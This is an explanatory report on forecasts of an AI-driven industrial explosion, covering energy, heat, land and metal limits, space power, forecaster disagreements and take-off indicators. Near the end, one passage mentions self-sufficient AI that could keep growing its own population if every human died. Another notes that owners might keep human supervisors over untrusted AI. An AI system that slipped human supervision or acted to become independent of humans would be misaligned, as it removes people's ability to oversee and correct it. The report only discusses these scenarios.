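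Designing and adjusting the machinery is another obstacle. The engineer wrote in January that language models couldn't yet design anything mechanical, and blamed incompetence for much of the past failure to automate fully. Engineers leave without explaining how their equipment works, and their successors make changes without knowing whether these help, so a process that works 99.99% of the time can slowly get worse. If that diagnosis is right, AI engineers could remove many weak links without any advance in robotics.

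*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) makes a theoretical case for a much longer wait. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and grasping, are hard for machines, while chess and algebra are the reverse. In the paper's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and computing capacity grows about 22% a year. Under these assumptions, machines can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

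Those 92 years depend heavily on the assumptions. If computing capacity doubled every year, the wait would be 27 years. Bara's figure for physical work is also nearly 300 times Carlsmith's estimate of the computation a human brain does in an hour, even though people do physical work with their brains. However, the example covers only half a million workers, and automating a whole country's workforce would take longer. The example shows that a long gap between cognitive and physical automation is possible, but it is poor evidence of how long.

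None of these dates is based on measured progress on industrial work. The known obstacles look solvable with years of engineering. The gap might be short if AGI could control robots, as Binder argues, but the history of self-driving cars suggests it could also last ten or twenty years. During that gap, the limit on output would depend on the share of industrial tasks that still needed people. If that share were 1% and workers could move to those tasks, output could double six times before reaching the limit.

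### The objections of 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assessed nine objections to very fast growth, which they defined as world output rising at least 30% above its previous record within a year. They concluded that none was decisive and that many were weak because nobody had quantified them.

They also calculated when growth could pass 30% a year without any new technology. If AI can fully replace an average worker, it does so when

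c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of the equipment that replaces one worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimated c at $15,000, counting only computing, which requires a savings rate of 20%. Binder's later estimates come to about $10,800, including a quarter of a $30,000 robot. At that cost, saving 16% would be enough, which is less than the United States invests now.

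The objection that capital and energy would run short has weakened since 2023. Binder calculates that these inputs limit growth to roughly one doubling a year, rather than to a few percent. A preference for human-made goods and services was never a strong objection to industrial growth, because factory owners don't care who made their steel, but it matters more for GDP. The objection based on regulation has become somewhat stronger as local opposition to data centres has grown.

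The objection that automation will be slow has weakened for cognitive work. Binder points out that AI systems have begun to prove open problems in mathematics and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. For physical work, the objection has more evidence behind it than it did in 2023, because Jones and Tonetti have since estimated how slowly machines took over human tasks in the past.

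Erdil and Besiroglu also considered alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. If owners don't trust the systems that run their factories, they may keep human supervisors even where machines could do the job. Supervision would then be a weak link that better robots would not remove. Its effect on growth would depend on how many factories one person could oversee.

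## Raw materials, waste heat and the ceiling on Earth

If machines could do every industrial task, growth would continue until something other than labour ran short. The sunlight reaching the Earth sets a ceiling about 13 doublings above present energy use, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's figures.

Energy use would reach this ceiling in about 300 years if it grew 3% a year, close to the recent pace for electricity. It would take 60 years at 15% a year, the rate at which AI's electricity demand has grown over the past five years, and 13 years if energy use doubled every year. Clouds, air and the limited efficiency of solar panels put the practical ceiling much lower. Even if people could use only 1% of the sunlight, they would lose fewer than seven of the 13 doublings.

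### Why larger reserves buy little time

If energy use starts at D a year and grows at a continuous rate g, a stock of fuel R that supplies all of it lasts for

t = ln(1 + gR/D) ÷ g

The table applies this formula to Nachtrieb and Smith's resource estimates. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could fuel fusion plants.

| Fuel | Years at constant use | At 3% growth | At 15% growth | At annual doubling |
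|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium | 1,000 | 115 | 34 | 9½ |
| The same plus deuterium | 25 billion | 680 | 147 | 34 |
| Ten times as much of everything in the second row | 250 billion | 760 | 162 | 37 |

The deuterium in the oceans holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the fuels in the ground combined, but if energy use doubles every year, it adds only about 25 years of supply. Disagreements about the size of reserves therefore matter little when growth is fast. For example, Nachtrieb and Smith count 20.8 trillion tonnes of coal, while Binder gives just over 10 trillion in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. With annual doubling, that difference changes the date of exhaustion by about a year.

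The formula gives the date when a fuel runs out, but costs rise well before then. It also assumes that the planet could tolerate the heat from burning the fuel, which is untrue for most of the deuterium.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so to radiate 1% more heat, that temperature must rise by about 0.25%.

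The Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight, roughly 70% of what it intercepts. Waste heat of about 1,200 TW, 60 times present energy use, would add 1% to that. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would shed the extra 1% by warming about 0.25%. From an average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin (15 °C), that is roughly 0.7 °C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would increase the warming. They turn the 1.2 °C of direct warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide into about 3 °C, and if they amplified waste heat as much, 1,200 TW would eventually cause nearly 2 °C of warming.

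The next table assumes that all energy comes from fuels, whether fossil, fission or fusion. It leaves out feedbacks and the effect of carbon dioxide.

| Doublings of energy use | Heat released | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.1 °C |
| 6 | 1,300 TW | 0.8 °C |
| 7 | 2,600 TW | 1.5 °C |
| 8 | 5,100 TW | 3 °C |
| 10 | 21,000 TW | 12 °C |
| 13 | 164,000 TW | 69 °C |

Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at the boiling point of water, which they calculate the planet would reach at about 22,000 times present energy use. Their formula starts from −18 °C, the temperature at which the planet radiates, rather than from the higher surface temperature. If the surface warmed in proportion to the radiating temperature, water would boil at about 11,000 times present use, one doubling sooner. Heat would ruin farming and make much of the world uninhabitable several doublings before either figure,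 so neither is a useful limit. In their simulation, deuterium burning also continues until about 2200, long after demand has passed the boiling limit.

Solar panels add much less heat because they use sunlight that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway. Suppose a square metre of pale desert receives 200 watts on average and reflects 35% of it, so it absorbs 130 watts. A dark panel in its place reflects 10%, absorbs 180 watts and sends 40 of them to a factory as electricity. All 180 watts become heat, either at the panel or at the factory, which is 50 more than the bare desert absorbed. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 100 watts of heat to deliver the same 40 watts of electricity.

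Solar power in a bright desert could therefore reach twice the output of fusion before causing the same warming. Panels over dark ground or sea would add almost no heat, and making other surfaces more reflective could offset the heat that panels do add. A solar economy would probably run short of land before it overheated the planet.

### Land

The plastic-film panels in Binder's minimal solar grid deliver about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. At that rate, supplying the world's present power use of 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Spain. After three doublings of that supply, the panels would cover 4 million square kilometres, and after five they would cover 16 million, roughly the area of all the world's cropland.

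Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would yield about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times present energy use, or just over eight doublings. This estimate is optimistic because most land gets less sun than a desert. However, a terawatt of electricity does more work than a terawatt of fuel, so useful output could grow somewhat more than energy use. The oceans cover more than twice as much area as the land. Floating panels already work on reservoirs and sheltered coasts, but the open sea would require much stronger platforms.

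Few societies would let panels cover even half of their land. Deserts could provide the land for the first several doublings with little loss of farmland, though this would do some harm to wildlife and to the people who live there. Each later doubling would take as much land as all the previous growth combined.

### Metals

Miners take the best deposits first, so rapid growth forces them into poorer ones, where each tonne of metal takes more machinery. Binder tests how much this matters by raising the amount of capital that mining needs. Doubling that amount for all mining, including oil and gas, lowers the economy's maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. Oil and gas account for most of the drop. Realistic increases for metals alone lower the rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of what an economy needs in order to expand.

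The table gives his estimates of how much the capital needed per tonne would rise as the economy grew, and what could replace or supplement each metal.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | rarely needed |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× | aluminium |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | seabed deposits |
| Cobalt | 1.7× | 2.5× | 4.0× | cobalt-free batteries |
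| Dysprosium (magnets) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | weaker magnets, other motors |
| Iridium (hydrogen production) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | alkaline electrolysers |

Copper is the most serious constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. Ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today, and each halving of the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. Recycling can't supply much of the growth because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock means mining about as much copper as has been mined to date. Binder estimates that miners would be working ore of 0.37% copper once the economy had doubled, and 0.15% once it was ten times as large.

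In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are thought to be scattered through ordinary minerals instead of forming grains of their own. Extracting them would mean breaking down the rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before mines had to use such rock. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

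Dysprosium, by contrast, is scarce because it occurs mixed with other rare earths. Getting enough is possible, but it would mean mining 50 to 100 times as much material as needed and discarding most of it. One region of the Pacific floor holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps, twice the reserves on land. No company had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because international rules were unfinished.

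Binder's estimates seem sound for the first three doublings, and they leave out substitution, which would lower costs. But growing the economy tenfold takes only 3.3 doublings, and nobody has good data on what mining would cost at 100 times today's scale.

The minimal solar grid would also run short of some rarer elements. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today, which are much smaller than the total amount in the Earth's crust. The last column divides reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

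| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

These quantities cover one complete grid. The panels last only a year, so an economy that doubled annually and never recycled them would use twice as much of their materials and reach the limits one doubling sooner.

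Caesium and iodine would run short before energy use had doubled twice from its present level, but neither shortage seems likely to stop growth. Seawater contains far more iodine than the grid would need, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is used only in the light-absorbing layer, which should be possible to make without it. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, but they take much longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

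### Oil, coal and carbon

Oil is the only major resource likely to run out during the economy's first few doublings. Binder writes that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust it, but his estimate for the first doubling implies that oil would run out when the economy reached about two and a half to three times its present size. Gas and coal would last longer, though the climate limits coal use more tightly than the amount in the ground does.

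Burning fossil fuels now releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45 °C. If fossil fuel use doubled every year, emissions over the first three years would total about 380 billion tonnes, equal to ten years at the present rate, and add just under 0.2 °C of warming. Emissions over the next three years would be eight times as large and add about 1.4 °C. This warming would last for centuries, whereas warming from waste heat fades once energy use falls.

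An economy could therefore start its expansion with fossil fuels without adding much warming, if it then stopped using them. It could also remove some of the carbon dioxide later. Capturing a tonne from the air now takes roughly 2 MWh of heat and electricity, so capturing 380 billion tonnes would take about half a year's energy supply for an economy using 160 TW. But owners of coal mines and power stations might resist closing them, and each year's delay would double emissions.

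### Expanding into space

Energy that people collect and use in space takes up no land and adds no heat to the Earth. A panel in orbit can get nearly continuous sunlight of about 1,360 watts per square metre, almost seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. But power beamed down to Earth would become heat here, just as fusion power would, so it could ease a shortage of land but would do little to raise the heat limit.

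Several companies plan to beam power anyway. *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?* (Foust, 2026) describes the start-up Overview Energy's plan to shine infrared lasers from orbit onto existing solar farms at night, starting as soon as 2030. Meta has agreed to buy up to 1 GW for its data centres. Overview has tested its beam from an aircraft and plans to launch equipment on another company's satellite in 2027 and its own demonstration satellite in 2028. A rival, Virtus Solis, has agreed to sell 100 MW to a data-centre start-up.

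Reflect Orbital wants to sell sunlight after dark using thousands of orbiting mirrors, the first of which is due to launch in 2027 (David, 2026, *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space*). The Pentagon is backing a power-beaming demonstration by Katalyst Space (Jewett, 2026, *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program*). So far, only small experiments have flown. In 2023, a Caltech prototype transmitted power across a short gap in orbit and sent a faint but detectable beam to the ground.

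Orbital data centres avoid the beaming problem because they use the power where they collect it and send down only data. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million of them, under the name Starmind, according to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX must launch the first by 2033, a tenth by 2035 and all of them by 2040. Astronomers and space-safety groups object to the light pollution and the risk of collisions. For comparison, about 14,000 active satellites were in orbit in early 2026, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*.

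Each satellite would supply about 120 kW, and the first should launch in late 2027, according to *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了* (胡, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia announced the satellites' computing hardware on 1 December, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). Operators sometimes request more satellites than they intend to build. Google plans to launch its own test satellites in early 2029. The start-up Starcloud flew a single data-centre chip in November 2025.

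According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX called its network a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole output of its star. The step would be very small, because a million satellites at 120 kW each would supply 0.12 TW, about 3% of the world's present electricity and 0.6% of its energy.

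Matching today's 20 TW would take 2 million rocket flights if the satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt and each rocket carried 100 tonnes. The world made only around 300 orbital launches in 2025. Building and reusing enough rockets would be harder than supplying the energy to launch them. A rocket of that size burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane, which contains as much energy as its cargo would generate in two months. SpaceX recovered the upper stage of its Starship for the first time in November 2026, but not the booster. Factories on the Moon could avoid most launches from Earth, if it proves possible to build ones that make all their own parts.

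Once energy use matched all the sunlight that reaches Earth, it could double about 31 more times before it equalled the Sun's total output. After that, an economy could not keep doubling every year, because the nearest other star is more than four light years away. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing. The arithmetic supports this for the distant future, though Smith works for Blue Origin, which sells rockets.

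Space can contribute little to the economy's first few doublings, but Earth can support those on its own. After three doublings, the economy would use 160 TW and have to replace oil and a few scarce elements, but waste heat would have warmed the planet by only about 0.1 °C. Growth confined to Earth would have to slow around the sixth to eighth doubling, because of waste heat or a shortage of land. A faster-growing economy would reach that point sooner, and growth could continue much further only if industry were already established in space.

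## The growth curves that forecasters propose

Binder's model of the changeover covers only the first three doublings of energy supply, but simple arithmetic can extend it. The table gives the number of years from full automation until energy output reaches a given multiple of today's. Cells marked "published" are Binder's results for American utilities, and the rest are extrapolations.

| Case | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
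|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend, without automation | 32 | 108 | 215 | 323 |
| Half-year lags, 50% savings | 4.3 (published) | 9.2 | 15.9 | 22.5 |
| Full reinvestment, no lags | 2.4 (published) | 5.2 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Full reinvestment, no lags, improving technology | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

At the past growth rate of 2.14% a year, reaching N times today's output takes ln(N) ÷ 0.0214 years.

With half-year lags and 50% savings, Binder's model also gives a figure for quadrupling, 6.6 years. For later growth, the delay equation stretches Binder's 20-month doubling time at half reinvestment to two years, so

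years = 6.6 + 2 × log₂(N ÷ 4)

With full reinvestment, people consume no more than they do today and all other output goes into growth. Energy supply reaches eight times today's level after 4.9 years, another published figure, and then doubles about once a year:

years = 4.9 + log₂(N ÷ 8)

The last case follows the same path but applies the whole-economy experience curve described earlier, which shortens each doubling by 21% for every doubling already completed. The second doubling takes 1.1 years instead of 1.4, and the tenth takes six and a half weeks.

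The improving-technology case has the weakest support, because nobody has shown that machinery and power stations would follow the whole-economy curve. It also leaves out construction lags, but this matters less than one might expect. With a three-month lag, the delay equation gives 2.9 years for output to grow from 8 to 1,000 times today's level, compared with 1.9 years without a lag.

The full-reinvestment case also depends on cheap energy. Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one if the economy replaces fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs. If the doubling time were two years from the fourth doubling on, a thousandfold increase would take about 19 years instead of 12.

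Consumption would limit growth less as the economy got larger. Today people consume about four-fifths of output. If output grew a hundredfold, they could consume ten times as much as now and still leave 92% for investment. An economy that started by saving 50% of its output could therefore raise that share towards 100% later without making anyone poorer, and reach the last two milestones sooner than the table suggests.

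Binder writes that everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. At a 50% savings rate, raising consumption tenfold requires about 16 times today's output, because a smaller share goes to consumers. The formula gives 10.6 years for that increase in output, so his estimate fits the slower of the automated cases.

### A slow start, a steep middle and a bend

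In each automated case, the first doubling takes longest because the economy has to rebuild its industry before energy production can grow quickly. Energy statistics alone might show little change for the first year or two. Growth then becomes steep in absolute terms. With full reinvestment and no lags, the tenth doubling adds about 10,000 TW in a year, roughly 500 times the world's present supply.

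Growth on Earth would have to slow before then. Solar panels covering all the land would yield about 300 times present energy use. If that is the ceiling, and the full-reinvestment case follows a logistic curve towards it after its third doubling, output reaches 100 times today's level after 9.1 years instead of 8.5, and 200 times after 11.1 years instead of 9.5. It never reaches 1,000 times. The last column of the table therefore describes an economy that has already moved much of its industry off the land, most likely into space.

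### The dispute over a thousandfold increase

In *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked three forecasters in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs and when energy use would rise a thousandfold. For the remote jobs, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. For the rise in energy use, Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

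Kokotajlo therefore put four years between the two milestones, and Erdil put 114. They differed by 36 years on when AI could do the remote jobs, and by 110 years on how much longer the growth in energy use would take. The difference between two medians is not exactly the median gap, but Erdil's other answers also imply a long gap. He gave a one-in-three chance that building AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. So he thought AGI would probably exist by 2177, but that in at least a quarter of the futures with AGI by then, energy use would still not have risen a thousandfold.

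Erdil's main reason was that he generally distrusted arguments with extreme conclusions. He said one could tell equally compelling stories for and against a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but not an account of what would slow the growth.

A reader commenting on *AI Timelines* raised a more concrete objection and put the chance of such a rise in 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. The reader argued that world energy use has never doubled in less than about 18 years and that a large power station takes five to ten years to build. Kokotajlo replied that this would be right for anything resembling today's industry, but that a million superintelligent systems directing a whole country might design an economy that grows much faster. For the reasons given earlier, the historical figures are poor evidence about an economy without a labour shortage. The objection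 about building times is stronger, because ten doublings in four years leave less than five months for each.

Kokotajlo's four-year interval is too short even by the most optimistic case in the table, which takes 6.1 years and starts from full automation. His interval starts earlier, when AI can do remote jobs, so it also has to include building the first robots. Another reader found four years surprisingly long and asked what would take that much time. Kokotajlo answered that AI able to do every job would probably arrive in the same year as AI able to do remote jobs, but that replacing the workers would take longer.

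Kokotajlo's forecast is also hard to test early. When a forum user proposed a bet on energy use in 2027, Kokotajlo said he expected nothing unusual that year because the growth would come later.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about when AI would become capable enough. Cotra expected more delay in turning a capable model into a useful worker. She later shortened her forecast because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks lasting a few hours. Self-sufficient AI would be able to keep growing its own population if every human died. The title page of *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee, describes her as thinking that such AI is nearly imminent. Lee thinks it might never happen.

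Erdil has changed his view of how fast the economy will grow more than his view of when fast growth will start. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* (2025) puts his median date for American growth above 5% a year at 2055–2060. But in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in 10 to 20 years. If energy kept up with the economy, a thousandfold increase in energy would come in the 2060s or 2070s, about a century before the date he gave in 2023.

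### AI 2027 and its sequels

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems automate AI research, become superintelligent, and then transform industry in about a year. To estimate this pace, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, his team started from the speed at which the United States converted its economy in the Second World War and guessed that superintelligent managers would be about five times as fast. He argued that Elon Musk builds up factories perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so human ability is not near a limit, and superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

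The result depends heavily on which wartime growth rate one multiplies by five. American fighter production grew at a continuous rate of 1.03 per year, and at five times that rate, output would double every seven weeks. Electricity grew at only 0.11 per year, and at five times that rate, it would double every 15 months, close to Binder's figure. Kokotajlo's examples are aircraft and drones, which existing factories could switch to making, so his method is more convincing for the first robots than for the energy supply. The comparison with Musk has a similar weakness, because one company can outgrow its rivals by buying from suppliers that don't have to grow as fast.

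Kokotajlo's upper limit, which he bases on how fast grass and algae grow, is a robot economy that doubles every few weeks, or possibly every few hours. He expects growth to start much more slowly and speed up as the robots improve. Carl Shulman suggests that solar energy payback times could fall to weeks or days, which implies a similar acceleration. Both figures depend on technology improving over many doublings, so neither is an estimate for the first years.

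The AI Futures Project has since checked its scenario's predictions about AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These checks support the software half of the scenario, but they can't test the industrial half, which comes after superintelligence.

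The AI Futures Project has also written a scenario for a slower path, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox write that even this slower path would involve growth of roughly a doubling every year. So governments could hold back the most capable AI and still have an industrial explosion, if less capable systems could run the factories.

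### Forecasts from economic models

Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and links that share to economic growth. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* reports that the model can produce GDP growth of 30% a year, which would double GDP in 2.6 years. Users choose how hard tasks are to automate, so this is a possible output rather than a central forecast. Energy and steel production could grow faster than GDP.

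RAND, an American research organisation, obtained a much lower figure from simulations covering 2025 to 2045. It found that embracing AI agents that can replicate themselves could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster on average. Added to ordinary American growth of 2%, that would double output in about 12 years. RAND calls its scenarios stylized and says they are not predictions. Growth could still be much faster than this average near the end of the period, because an economy that automates gradually spends most of those 20 years short of full automation.

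### How to tell that a take-off has begun

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 American statistics that should rise if machines start to replace labour as the main source of growth. Its latest reading is from 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of take-off | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
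| None | growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and primary energy use; capital's share of value throughout the supply chain, in electronics and in the highest-scoring industry |

Total factor productivity measures output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. The supply-chain indicators trace a dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers and measure how much of it goes to the owners of capital instead of workers. If that share reached 100%, the industry making the product and all its suppliers would need no human labour.

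The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades each indicator by comparing it with a simulated range of ordinary outcomes. It estimates the trend and normal fluctuations from data up to 2019, then assumes the trend stayed flat after 2010. A reading above 80% of the simulated outcomes counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. About one indicator in five, or two or three of the 12, would pass the lower threshold by chance, but six passed it in July.

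That excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because the indicators overlap and the method assumes flat trends after 2010. Any series that kept rising as before therefore counts as evidence, and both "strong" indicators are long-running upward trends. The supply-chain indicators come closest to measuring whether machines can reproduce themselves, and they are flat or slightly falling.

In May, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no evidence in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. Those counts have changed since then only because real interest rates moved from no evidence to mild evidence. Investors would demand higher interest if they expected to become much richer, but rates also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

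Physical statistics could show a take-off sooner. If Binder's model is right, machine-tool orders should rise first, followed by steel output and construction. These orders swing widely with the business cycle, so one good year would be weak evidence of a take-off. Two doublings in a row in several countries would be hard to explain without automation, especially if machine-tool makers were among the main buyers.

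Robot output is a useful sign only once it is large, and humanoid output would have to grow more than 90-fold from its probable 2026 level to reach 5 million a year. What the robots do matters as much as their number. A million robots used for entertainment would add nothing to industrial capacity. A fall in the human work-hours needed to build each robot would show that robots were starting to do the work of building robots.

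Electricity growth would confirm a take-off only after it had begun. Doubling in 4.3 years requires average growth of about 17% a year, whereas the IEA forecasts 3.6% for 2026. Even China's supply grew by only about 12% a year in its best decade, so sustained world growth above 12% would be new. Smaller increases could come from data centres, heat pumps and electric cars without an industrial explosion.

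Factory employment and goods prices could be misleading indicators, because both might rise early in the boom before automation lowered them. *Explosive growth from substitution*, which defines take-off as AI becoming independent of labour, notes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. By the time that share fell sharply, the transition could already be well under way.

### Start date, growth rate and willingness to build

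Much of the disagreement among people who expect explosive growth is now about when it will start. Erdil expects the economy to double every year or two, about as fast as Binder does, but he puts the start decades later than Kokotajlo would. Moving full automation from 2028 to 2058 delays every milestone by 30 years, while the three automated cases in the table reach a hundredfold increase in energy output within only about ten years of each other.

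Kokotajlo and Binder forecast different growth rates because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to redesign industry, while Binder holds technology fixed. Both forecasts also differ from those of most economists, which is consistent with the survey by Karger and colleagues. Part of the gap with economists comes from different definitions, since some forecasts assume AI that does most remote jobs and others assume an economy without human workers.

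Willingness to build affects both when automation starts and how fast output then grows. Governments can postpone automation, as in *AI 2040*, or allow it and limit construction, and households can consume more of the output. The AI Futures Project says its current forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out deliberate delay. The automated cases in the table also leave out refusals to build. Someone who accepts Binder's calculation can therefore still expect slow growth if they think countries will agree to restrict the robots.

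Robots that could run a factory unaided would settle most of the argument about the start date, and the response of governments and investors would show how much they wanted to build. The growth rate would take longest to establish, because the first doubling of energy supply takes at least two years in every case, and only the second and third would show whether growth was holding steady or speeding up.
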